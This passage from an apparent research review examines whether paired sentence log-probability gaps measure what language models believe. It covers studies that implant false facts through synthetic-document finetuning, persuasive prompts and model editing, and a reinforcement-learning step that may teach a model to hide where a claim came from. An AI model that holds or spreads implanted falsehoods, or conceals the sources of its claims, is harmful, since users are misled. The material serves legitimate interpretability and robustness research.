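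The new preferences also carried over only partly to Russian. Correct answers to the same questions became rarer, as in English, but the models gave more ambiguous answers instead of choosing the false one.

The models could also justify their false answers, at least early in training. One explained that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that training changed more than the wording of the answer. But their prompt included the false answer and asked for the reasoning behind it. A model that defends whatever answer it is given would produce much the same text. Later in training, the models kept the false answers but could no longer explain them, and some repeated "5 × 6 = 25" over and over.

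Performance on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, also fell. In the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy dropped from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41, depending on the share of false training data. The researchers attribute this drop to the false facts, but a model of the same size that they trained the same way on true text lost a similar amount, about 0.15 to 0.17, by late in its run. The HellaSwag results are therefore weak evidence that false beliefs spread into the model's reasoning.

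Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten models of 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable or being lovable. They then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation and counted the reply with the highest log-probability per token as the model's choice. In parts of the questionnaire unlike the training material, models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

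The training also changed the models' behavior. On factual questions that the models could answer correctly, those trained on reactions that follow from the belief that they are incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief.

Wu and colleagues also found that the effect of training depended on how the text was framed. Llama-3.1-8B's choices shifted by 22.0 points when it learned the reactions as its own replies, but by 11.2 when it learned the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet. It learned to predict the sentences about equally well in both cases. If preferences depended only on how often the model had seen certain words, the two shifts should have been much closer. These results support using relative likelihoods to detect what a model has learned. However, they concern which reply scored highest, so they provide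 little evidence about whether a larger gap means a stronger belief.

### The size of the gap and the firmness of a belief

We usually expect a strong belief to be hard to change. Churina and colleagues tested something close to this with activation patching. They copied activations, which are part of a model's internal state, from a version of the model that still preferred the true answers into a version that preferred the false ones. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases.

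Their correlations go against their conclusion that the most strongly held false beliefs were the hardest to repair. The correlation between an item's gap before the repair and its largest improvement from patching was −0.58 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Gaps that favour the false answer are negative, so these correlations mean that items with stronger false preferences tended to improve more. This may be only because they had more room to improve. Either way, the result doesn't show that a large gap makes a belief resistant to change.

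The differences between facts also fit poorly with a simple idea of strength. Concrete facts that appear often in ordinary text moved further towards the false answer than specialised or dated ones. One would expect a model's beliefs about common facts to be the firmest, since it has seen them so often. The training text for those items may have been more effective, or a well-established answer may be easy to overwrite when the new text is so repetitive.

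### Predicting decisions from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number for each case could explain a model's judgements and decisions. They ran nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings. In one, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

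Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The researchers assumed that a hidden number between 0 and 1, which they call z, lay behind all 16 responses. The stated probability varies around z, and each decision depends on it as follows:

log-odds of choosing the action = a + b × log-odds of z

Each prompt has its own values of a and b. Because b must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. Suppose that a is 4.39 and b is 2 for a decision about screening. A model with a 10% degree of belief that the patient is ill will recommend screening half the time. At 20% it will recommend screening about 84% of the time, and at 5% about 18% of the time. A larger b would make this change sharper, and with a large enough b the model would behave almost as if it had a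 fixed threshold.

The researchers fitted these numbers on one set of cases and tested them on new ones. For each new case, they estimated z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to responses with more than two possible values and is 0.5 for guessing. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. If the responses were separate reactions to the wording of each prompt, one number should not have predicted so many of them.

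The researchers also framed the same choice in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was at least 33.3%, offered it a bet that wins two points or loses one, or told it that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. All three framings imply the same threshold for someone who only wants the best average result. Weaker models often required a higher probability before accepting the bet, but the strongest models mostly did not. For the best models, a formula fitted to two of the framings also predicted decisions in the third, and a formula fitted to two of the settings predicted decisions in the remaining setting.

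A single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models and much less for weak ones. The researchers calculated these percentages after subtracting the 0.5 expected from guessing from each concordance. For example, if all the other responses gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

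This is the best evidence that "belief" is a useful description of what capable models do, but the researchers never calculated a score gap. Their prompts also told the model to reason before answering, while a sentence score involves no written reasoning. In a further experiment with two of the models, they sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case and five stated probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A score gap may therefore reflect an initial opinion that the model later revises, and it may predict quick answers better than decisions made after reasoning.

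### Implanting false facts

Researchers can test a belief measure further by implanting a false fact and checking whether the model treats it like something it has always known. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of doing this, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B:

- Prompting puts a persuasive description of the false fact in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The researchers wrote 20 versions with the help of another model and used the most effective one.
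- Editing changes selected parts of the model directly. They used a method called AlphaEdit.
- Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true. They used 40,000 of these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to obvious errors, such as an inverse cube law for gravity. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

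A model that believes the claim about cakes should use it even when nobody mentions baking temperatures. The researchers had models write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models given the false fact in their prompt or trained on synthetic documents often used it in such tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make models do this. It could change one statement or consequence of a fact without making the model's other answers agree with it.

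Models trained on documents usually kept the false fact under pressure, while prompted models often abandoned it. The researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Some of the trained models tried to persuade the opposing model that the fact was true. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one example, Qwen3-32B considered the usual advice to bake at 350°F and still chose 450°F.

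Even training on documents did not make a model treat a false claim as true in every task. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text that stated it. A paired probe based on the physics problems would have detected a belief in the law that did not appear in the model's critique.

Slocum and colleagues found that a convincing prompt makes a model answer direct questions as if a false claim were true. Such a prompt would probably also push the score gap towards the false version, though they didn't measure score gaps. The same gap could then come from a claim that the model abandons when first challenged or from one that it defends in an argument. Rewording the question wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference, because the same prompt would precede every rewording.

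The researchers found that models applied a false fact to related tasks better after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of a single description. A model might therefore give the same answer to every rewording of a claim but fail to apply the claim elsewhere.

### False facts in the prompt

Prompting can have a deeper effect if the model has had the right training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts. A marked field before each document stated its false fact. They then put a new false fact in the field and asked the model about it.

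They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. The original Qwen3-8B did this in 9% of responses to simple questions. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. The second condition matters a lot because when the original model went along with a false fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from, as a person might when asked about the plot of a novel. A score gap on the claim alone would not distinguish these answers from belief.

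The implanted beliefs were weaker when the user challenged the model's answer, first by asking whether it was sure and then by saying that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The trained model held on to the false fact more often than the original model did, but less often than models trained on documents about that one fact. This test may not measure belief alone, since a model may also give up a correct answer because it tends to defer to users. Comparing the models is more informative than looking at the result for any one of them.

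Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that the training may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt. In general, a good score on a behavioural measure is less informative once researchers have trained the model to do well on it. The same would apply to a score gap if developers trained models on it.

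Their study does include a measure close to a paired probe, and it worked well. To check whether the training had damaged the model's knowledge of what exists, the researchers asked whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They averaged the result over three wordings and three system prompts, then subtracted the average for 24 fictional things, such as Hogwarts, from the average for 24 real ones. The model trained on many facts kept most of its ability to tell the two groups apart, while models trained on documents about a single fact lost it. Three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no clear decline in any of the models.

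### Checking inside the model

If behaviour can't settle what a model believes, its activations might help. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones by their activations. In *Believe It or Not*, a standard probe classified most implanted facts as true and the original facts as false, except where the implanted facts were most obviously wrong. This held whether the facts were implanted by training or by prompting, even though prompted models often abandoned them when challenged.

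The researchers then built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the probe to find the false ones. It caught most of them but missed some of the most plausible false facts from synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false facts. For instance, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of this.

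Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle of a model into words. They measured how prominent words such as "false" and "wrong" were while a model processed a claim. In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the model trained on many facts, a false fact gave about the same low reading as a true one. So there was no internal sign that this model rejected the false fact, although it was more likely to abandon the fact under push-back than a model trained on that fact alone. Either the lens misses some forms of doubt, or a model can abandon a claim that it had been treating as true.

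In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to linear probes of whole layers and of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, as their activations separated true statements from false ones. They also met the use criterion, since pushing the activations in the direction a probe found reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data met the uniformity criterion by finding directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

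These results make it more plausible that models have something worth calling a belief, but they don't show that the score gap measures it. Mendozza and Søgaard could adjust the representation and see the behaviour change, while a score gap is itself an output and may have many causes. And because the models had trouble with coherence, a contradiction in a paired probe may come from the beliefs themselves and not just from the wording of the test.

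### Uses the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using the gap to track changes in one model. If a researcher scores the same pair in the same wording before and after an update, a shift from clearly positive to clearly negative shows that the model has learned to prefer the other version. Churina and colleagues recommend this comparison for models that are regularly trained on new text, because a model's preference can weaken before any of its answers change. Researchers need to report the results for each fact, since in that experiment the average looked good even though the model's preference had already reversed on some facts.

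Comparing gaps across different claims has less support. A gap of 6 on one fact and 3 on another doesn't establish that the model believes the first more strongly, because length and word frequency can also affect each gap. A large gap also doesn't show that the model would defend the claim or that the claim is true, since a model that has learned a falsehood thoroughly may give it the higher score in every wording.

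When a wrong answer would have serious consequences, the score gap is more useful for choosing which claims to examine than for determining what the model believes. A researcher could start with the claims whose gaps have changed most, then test whether the model uses them in related tasks and keeps them when challenged.

Researchers could test more directly whether a larger gap means a stronger belief. They could measure the gaps for a set of facts, train the model on equal amounts of text contradicting each fact, and record how much text it takes to reverse each preference. If preferences with larger initial gaps consistently took more text to reverse, even after allowing for length and word frequency, there would be a good case that the gap measures strength of belief.

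## The view that the score gap reflects wording more than belief

Language models learn to predict text, and people don't write sentences in proportion to how true they are. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely people are to express its message and how likely they are to word it that way. The score gap between two opposite statements could therefore be large because people are more likely to write one of them, whatever the model has learned about the facts.

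### Messages and wordings

Hu and colleagues give the clearest account of how these parts combine. They treat a sentence as the product of two hidden variables, the message m that somebody wants to express and g, which is 1 if the sentence follows the rules of grammar and 0 if it contains an error. The probability of a string s is

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. Errors are rare, so the log-probability of a grammatical sentence is close to log P(m), the log-probability of its message. An ungrammatical version with one error has roughly the same message term plus a penalty for the error:

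log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here ε is the chance of making an error, and A is a factor that Hu and colleagues treat as constant across pairs. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m) and leaves only the penalty, so a closely matched pair can test a model's grammar even when the message is unusual.

If the two sentences' messages aren't matched, the difference in message can affect their probabilities more than the difference in grammar. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", probably because people mostly write about one moon.

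Hu and colleagues don't discuss belief probes, but their equation shows why these are a harder case than grammar tests. Both sentences in a belief probe are grammatical, so there is no error penalty to isolate, and their messages differ by design. The score gap is therefore approximately log P(m₊) − log P(m₋), the term that a grammar test is meant to cancel.

The term also covers more than content. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues count "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as different messages, although they describe the same event. P(m) is therefore the probability that somebody expresses certain content in certain words. If c is the content and w the wording, we can split the gap in two:

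gap ≈ [log P(c₊) − log P(c₋)] + [log P(w₊ | c₊) − log P(w₋ | c₋)]

Using the same sentence frame for both statements is meant to make the second bracket zero. This works if people who want to say that lead is heavier choose "lead is heavier than water" as often as people who want to say the opposite choose "lead is lighter than water". But the second group could also write "water is heavier than lead", and if they usually do, the bracket isn't zero. Even when it is zero, the first bracket measures how often people express each claim, not how likely the claim is to be true.

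### How wording gets into the gap

The simplest problem is that one opposing word may be more common than the other. If "larger" is three times as common as "smaller" in a given sentence frame, this difference adds about 1.1 to every gap, whatever the sentence is about.

Hénot-Mortier, in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (2024), encountered this problem with 107 pairs of opposite adjectives. People readily infer from "He is not tall" that he is short, but less readily infer from "He is not short" that he is tall. Three of the four models tested showed a similar asymmetry in their sentence scores. Hénot-Mortier found that differences in word frequency might partly explain this apparent grasp of what the words imply. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so this is evidence about the method more than about current systems.

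People also seldom write down the obvious. "The driver was awake" is an odd thing to write because nearly every driver is, while "The driver was asleep" might begin a news report. Suppose 99 drivers in 100 are awake, and a writer is 200 times as likely to mention a sleeping driver's state as an awake driver's. The sentence about the sleeping driver is then about twice as common. A model that predicted such text perfectly would have a gap of −0.70, which converts to a 33% probability that the driver is awake. Changing the frame can't fix this, because the distortion comes from what people choose to mention.

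Synonyms cause a different distortion, because they divide a claim's probability between them. For example, a model might give a 60% chance to a sentence saying that a fertiliser makes yields go up and 40% to one saying that it makes them go down. If the 60% is split equally among "increases", "raises", "boosts" and "improves", and the 40% equally between "decreases" and "reduces", then "increases" gets 15% and "decreases" gets 20%. A researcher who compared only those two words would wrongly conclude that the model favours the claim that yields go down. Adding up the probabilities of the synonyms on each side would recover the 60% and 40%, provided that the researcher included every synonym.

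Longer wordings also usually score lower. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about identifying a mineral. The answer "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" had a log-probability of −28.9, while "Streak test", which names the same procedure, had −10.6, making it almost 90 million times as probable. Scores can differ widely even between sentences of the same length. "Talc is softer than diamonds" scored −18.5, while "Diamond is harder than talc", which makes the same comparison in the same number of words, scored −10.5, a ratio of about 3,000 to 1.

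Dividing by the number of tokens can overcorrect for length, as in the "souvenir" example, and the error can be large in comparisons between models or languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tests this with 50 small models trained on parallel text in ten languages. Text split into more tokens tended to get a better average score per token (the correlation between the number of tokens and the average surprisal was −0.93). By this measure, an English-only GPT-2 seemed better at Russian than at English. Total sentence scores had no significant correlation with length in tokens, characters or bytes.

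Opposites also often appear in similar contexts, as Hénot-Mortier points out, since anything that can be heavy can also be light. A model may have learned that a comparison of weight belongs in a sentence without having learned which object is heavier. Its scores for the two words will then be close, and a small difference in word frequency can determine which one scores higher.

*On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) measured how often opposites appear together in 17.7 million sentences of American English. Of the opposite adjectives, 97% appeared in the same sentence more often than chance would predict, compared with 76% of synonyms. The opposites were also closer together, averaging 14 words apart against 17 for synonyms. Cao and colleagues didn't measure how this affects a model's scores, but they warn that models could use such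 patterns as a shortcut in sentence-completion tests. In a prompt that begins "Water is light, but lead is", the word "light" may by itself make "heavy" more probable. Keeping both opposing words out of the text that the two versions share is safer.

### Swapping the two things compared

For relations with a direction, a researcher can estimate the preference for a word and subtract it. Suppose that a model prefers "larger" to "smaller" by 1.2 in log-probability whatever the subject, and that its belief that A is larger than B is worth 0.8. If we always subtract the score for "smaller" from the score for "larger", the two orders give

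A is larger/smaller than B: 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0

B is larger/smaller than A: 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4

Both gaps are positive. Taken at face value, they mean that the model is 88% confident that A is larger than B and 60% confident that B is larger than A. The belief is half the difference between the gaps, (2.0 − 0.4)/2 = 0.8, and the preference for the word is half their sum, (2.0 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2. The corrected belief is equivalent to 69% confidence that A is larger than B.

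A fixed preference for one word cancels out, as it does with the reversed paraphrases of "lead is heavier than water", and so does a fixed preference for naming A or B first.

The correction assumes that the effects of belief and wording add, so that the preference for "larger" is the same in both orders. If that preference is 1.2 when A comes first but only 0.6 when B does, the gaps are 2.0 and −0.2, and half their difference is 1.1. This overstates the belief by 0.3, which is half the difference between the two word preferences. The error is undetectable from the two gaps alone, because a belief of 1.1 with a constant word preference of 0.9 would produce the same gaps.

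The assumption is likely to fail when people habitually use one of the two things as a yardstick. Journalists like to describe a wildfire as larger than Manhattan. They have much less reason to describe one as smaller, and hardly anybody describes Manhattan by comparing it to a wildfire. "Larger" therefore gets a boost when the fire comes first but not when Manhattan does. For a fire that is smaller than Manhattan, the corrected gap could still favour the false claim.

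A researcher can partly check the assumption by calculating half the sum for many pairs of things. If the preference for "larger" is fixed, the result should be about the same each time. Large variation would show that the preference depends on the subject. Similar results would support the assumption but not prove it, since the preference could differ between the two orders and still have the same average for every pair.

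### Subtracting a neutral context

Many claims have nothing to swap. "The human hand has an odd number of bones" is about one thing, so the researcher needs another way to estimate how much the model prefers "odd" to "even". One option is to measure the gap between the same two words in a sentence that gives no reason to choose either, and subtract it:

corrected gap = gap in the claim − gap in the neutral sentence

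Suppose the gap for the statements about the number of bones in the hand is 2.1 and the gap for "The box contains an odd/even number of objects" is 0.6. Subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected gap of 1.5, and the confidence that the number of bones is odd falls from 89% to 82%.

Choosing the neutral sentence is difficult. "Odd" also means strange, so a shorter sentence such as "It was an odd/even number" might have a gap of 1.3. Subtracting that would leave only 0.8, or 69%. Both sentences look neutral, and there is no obvious way to tell which better matches the preference for "odd" in the sentence about the hand. A researcher could use several neutral sentences and report how much the result changes. For comparisons, a researcher could also use made-up names, as in "A dax is larger than a wug", but these may be so unlike ordinary text that the model's preferences change.

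Janeiro and colleagues tested a version of this correction on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They subtracted each answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 61.2% for an English model with a billion parameters, and from 66.3% to 56.9% for a Spanish model of the same size. The answers to a question are often worded quite differently, so the correction had much more to remove than it would in a closely matched pair, but it can evidently remove useful information along with the bias.

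Correcting for the frequency of each word is simpler. Hu and colleagues tried a score that subtracts each token's general log-frequency and averages over the sentence. It was among the best of the five scores they tested at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but no score had an AUROC above 0.75. A word's general frequency also only roughly predicts its frequency in a particular sentence frame.

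### Different paraphrases, different probabilities

*Apples to Apples?* argues that there is no reason a good model should give all paraphrases of a claim the same probability. Most paraphrases carry similar but not identical information. For example, "Do you know how to play chess?" asks whether somebody knows the rules, while "Can you play chess?" may ask that too, but could also ask whether they have a board or are allowed to play.

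The paper offers this as an argument and doesn't test it. It seems right, and the conclusion would hold even for perfect paraphrases, because people use some expressions more than others. A difference in total score between two paraphrases therefore doesn't indicate inconsistency. A paired probe requires only that the gap between the claim and its opposite stay about the same when both are reworded in the same way.

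A related experiment in the paper compares models' scores for English sentences and for two independent German translations of them. The ranking of the two languages by total sentence score was unstable with 1 to 100 sentences, but at around 500 it stabilized and was the same with either translation. A paired probe should be less noisy because it subtracts the scores of two similar sentences, but a probe with five paraphrases of one claim averages over far fewer sentences.

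### Scoring each answer by its best wording

Janeiro and colleagues propose a different solution, ParaEval, which scores several wordings of each answer option instead of correcting one. Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to five alternatives for each option, right or wrong, and the option's score is the highest log-probability among the original and its alternatives. They reason that a model that knows a fact should give it a high probability in at least one natural wording, even if the test's wording is unfamiliar.

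To check this, the researchers needed models with the same knowledge but different habits of wording. They trained one billion-parameter English model on ordinary web text and another on the same text after translating it into Spanish and back. Under standard scoring, the first model led by 2.3 percentage points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag. Under ParaEval, it led by 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and trailed by 1.3 on HellaSwag. Translation must have lost some information, so the models' knowledge can't have been exactly equal, but most of the original difference seems to have come from wording.

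Taking the best wording raised the scores of right and wrong answers by almost the same amount. For the English model on ARC-Easy, right answers gained 1.50 in log-probability on average and wrong answers 1.79, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. For a Spanish model on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, right answers gained 1.83 and wrong answers 1.71. The researchers report that accuracy rose by 4.0 points, but their main results show rises of only 2.3 to 2.7 on that test. Accuracy changed about as much on some other tests, falling by about 3 points on HellaSwag for all three sizes of the English model and rising by 4.3 points for one Spanish model on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

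These totals don't show how many individual answers changed. On ARC-Easy, the English model changed from wrong to right on 102 questions and from right to wrong on 149. The Spanish model's accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, but 126 of its answers became right and 124 became wrong. Some of these changes revealed knowledge that awkward wording had hidden. Others suggest that the model had been right only because the wrong answers were badly worded.

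A few of the examples are close to paired probes. In a question about speed at depth, the correct answer "They slow down" scored 2.6 higher than "They speed up", or odds of about 13 to 1. With the best alternative wordings, "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the wrong answer led by 0.1. The two answers in each pair share a frame, so matching the frames didn't make the gap stable. In a Spanish question about waves, moving the verb from the end of the sentence to the beginning changed a lead of 0.1 for the right answer into a lead of 1.3 for the wrong one. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their point, and the models were small, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are.

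The effect persists in larger models. In four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, rewording only the right answers and keeping the best score raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. A researcher who polished only the true statement in each pair could similarly make a model appear to know more than it does.

However, paired probes shouldn't simply use ParaEval's rule. The best wording of a claim and the best wording of its opposite may use different frames, and comparing them would bring back the differences that pairing is meant to remove. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of synonyms. In the fertiliser example, the best word for the more likely claim still has a probability of 15%, compared with 20% for the best word for the other claim.

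### Asking for agreement instead

Researchers can keep a statement's own probability out of the result by showing the model the statement and asking whether it agrees. But the way the statement is written can still affect the answer, as Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) show in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*.

The researchers asked four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to rate 239 policy statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), 30 times each. One statement was that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate on entry. The researchers then rewrote the statements in six ways. Four kept the meaning, for example by using the passive or by replacing "request" with "make a request for". The other two reversed it, by adding "not" or by using an opposite, such as "unable" for "able".

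The researchers counted a flip when a model took clear but inconsistent positions on a statement and its rewrite. For an opposite, this means agreeing with both statements or disagreeing with both. Depending on the rewrite, flip rates ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% for Gemma-3-4B and from 0% to 14.3% for Qwen3-14B, with the other two models in between. Opposites caused more flips than paraphrases.

Some of these flips may be reasonable. A person who wants the law to leave the matter to each venue might reject both the claim that organisers should be able to ask for a certificate and the claim that they should be unable to. The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain, because the researchers counted only pairs where the model took a clear position on both statements. The larger models did so less often, so their lower flip rates may come partly from giving more neutral answers.

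Wording affected Gemma-3-12B's ratings in the study, but less than content did. Rewrites that kept the meaning typically changed the rating by 0.5 to 0.9 points on the seven-point scale, while ratings of two different policy statements typically differed by 1.6 to 1.75 points.

### What careful pairing can and can't remove

Defenders of the score gap can accept most of this and reply that pairing is meant to address it. Two versions in the same frame share nearly all their words, are about the same length and have the same topic. A paired probe never compares two different frames, so it would not produce the 3,000 to 1 ratio between the two sentences about talc and diamonds. Pairing also helped in Hu and colleagues' grammar tests, where the models ranked the grammatical sentence first in about 80% of matched pairs but were poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they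 were unmatched.

Sentence scores can also separate true claims from false ones very well. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made false versions by changing one name, such as changing "The capital of Malta is Valletta" to "The capital of Malta is Brasília". They scored each sentence by the average surprisal of its main words. The AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 across three kinds of fact and four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

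This result is less impressive because the prompt stated the true fact first. The model read something like "Since the capital of Malta is Valletta, therefore the capital of Malta is Brasília", so it could have recognised the mismatch without knowing anything about Malta. But Qwen3-4B also did well on the capitals without this help, once the researchers adjusted the threshold between true and false. This is good evidence that sentence scores reflect factual knowledge and not just habits of wording.

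It is less clear whether this carries over to opposing relational words. "Valletta" appears near "Malta" far more often than "Brasília" does, so word association leads to the true answer. Association helps much less in choosing between "heavier" and "lighter", since both words appear in comparisons of weight.

Shi and colleagues also tested cases where association and truth conflict. They gave Llama-3.2-3B the text "John is in the bedroom. John is in the" and found that "kitchen" was among the three most likely next words, although it contradicts the first sentence. When they asked the model directly whether the two statements were contradictory, it answered correctly. On a set of such sentences about people and rooms, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 depending on the model. On a large collection of everyday sentence pairs labelled by people, it was 0.67 to 0.70.

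Careful pairing removes most effects of length and topic, and swapping removes a fixed preference for one word, but neither removes an association between a particular subject and a particular word. For example, a model may give "larger" a higher probability after "elephant" even when the comparison is with a blue whale. Such an association can affect every paraphrase in the same way, and then the spread across paraphrases won't reveal it.

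A researcher could test how much such associations matter by balancing the claims so that the more common opposing word is correct half the time. The set would include many comparisons in which the thing people usually call large is the smaller of the two. If the model does equally well on all of the claims, wording probably has little influence on its preferences. If it does well only where the familiar wording is true, most of its apparent knowledge may reflect familiarity with the wording.

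Claims like the one about the sleeping driver need a separate test, because their score gap depends on what people bother to mention. The researcher could ask the model directly what proportion of drivers are awake and compare the answer with the score gap. If the model answers "nearly all" but the gap is negative, the model has learned the fact and the gap does not measure it.

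## Whether a claim and its opposite get matching answers

Asking a model directly allows a stricter test. If a claim and its opposite cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to one. This requirement, called complementarity, holds whichever claim is true, so a researcher can check it without knowing the right answer.

If a model's answers depend only on how probable it takes a claim to be, its answers about the claim and its opposite will match, meaning that the two probabilities add up to 1. If its answers also depend on the wording, it may give both statements high probabilities or both low ones.

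### How a comparison can hide a contradiction

The score gap can't fail this test, because converting it into a probability assumes that one of the two versions must appear. The probabilities for the claim and its opposite therefore always add up to one. The probabilities of the options in a multiple-choice question also have a fixed total. To detect a failure, the researcher has to ask about the claim and its opposite in separate requests and compare the answers without rescaling them to add up to one.

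Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 80% for "The human hand has an odd number of bones" and 60% for the version with "even". The two probabilities add up to 140% instead of 100%, so the answers are inconsistent. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, a difference of 0.98 in favour of "odd". A model that gave 62% and 38% would have the same difference, even though its answers are consistent.

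We can split each answer's log-odds into a general lean towards "True", r, and a preference for the claim over its opposite, b:

log-odds for the claim = r + b

log-odds for the opposite = r − b

In the example, r is 0.90 and b is 0.49. The two probabilities add up to one only if r is zero, but r cancels when we subtract. So if the probabilities don't add up to one, something besides the claim affects the answers, but the preference b may still be meaningful.

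A model can pass the test even if it has a general preference for the word "odd", which would become part of b. This preference would raise one answer and lower the other, leaving the sum at one. The test can detect a habit of agreeing with statements, but the corrections for word frequency are still needed.

### Two requests with the same information

Imel and Qi tested complementarity in simulations where language models play members of a group who influence each other's opinions. In each round, each member, or agent, receives its own previous probability for a claim and the probabilities its neighbours reported, then reports a new probability.

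The researchers changed the whole request and not only the claim. They replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p, and left the evidence alone. In one pair, a sealed box held a single token that had to be red or blue. One request asked about red, with an earlier probability of 25% and reports from four neighbours of 80%, 80%, 20% and 20%. The other asked about blue, with an earlier probability of 75% and reports of 20%, 20%, 80% and 80%. Both contain the same information, so the two answers, q₀ and q₁, should add up to one. The discrepancy is

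δ = q₀ + q₁ − 1

A positive δ means that the two statements together got too much probability.

The researchers first tested 2,304 states that agents had reached in a simulation with Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. The paired answers added up to 1.18 on average. The agents had read an official source one round earlier, and the average fell to 0.89 when the researchers put that source back into the request. The model's lean towards agreement therefore changes with what the request contains, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it.

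On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, the average sum was 1.19. It was 1.35 for claims that fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for claims they had refuted, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the second average, where individual pairs missed by 0.29. Imel and Qi wrote the negations themselves, and some negations also changed the tense or a word such as "may", so those pairs may not be exact opposites.

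Their 24 miniature worlds remove that doubt because exactly one statement in each pair must be true. Here they also tested Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B and wrote one paraphrase of every statement. Half of the requests included an audit record that gave the outcome, such as the colour of the token. All three models failed the test with and without the record. The average absolute discrepancy was two to ten times the change that a paraphrase caused, so a study that only reworded the claim would have missed most of the inconsistency.

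The comparison isn't quite like for like, because switching a claim to its opposite changes every number in the request and paraphrasing it changes none. If a report of 80% raises an answer more than a report of 20% lowers it, the model will fail the test because of how it handles numbers rather than how it reads the claim. A single paraphrase is also a mild test of sensitivity to wording, and more varied paraphrases might have caused larger changes.

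The average discrepancy also gives a misleading picture of the failures. With the audit record in view, Qwen3-4B's answers matched exactly in 215 of 288 pairs. Its average discrepancy was about 0.17, so the other 73 pairs must have averaged about 0.67, and the model flatly contradicted itself on many of them. Most of the inconsistency came from worlds about the order of two events, membership of a set, or whether a number was below a threshold.

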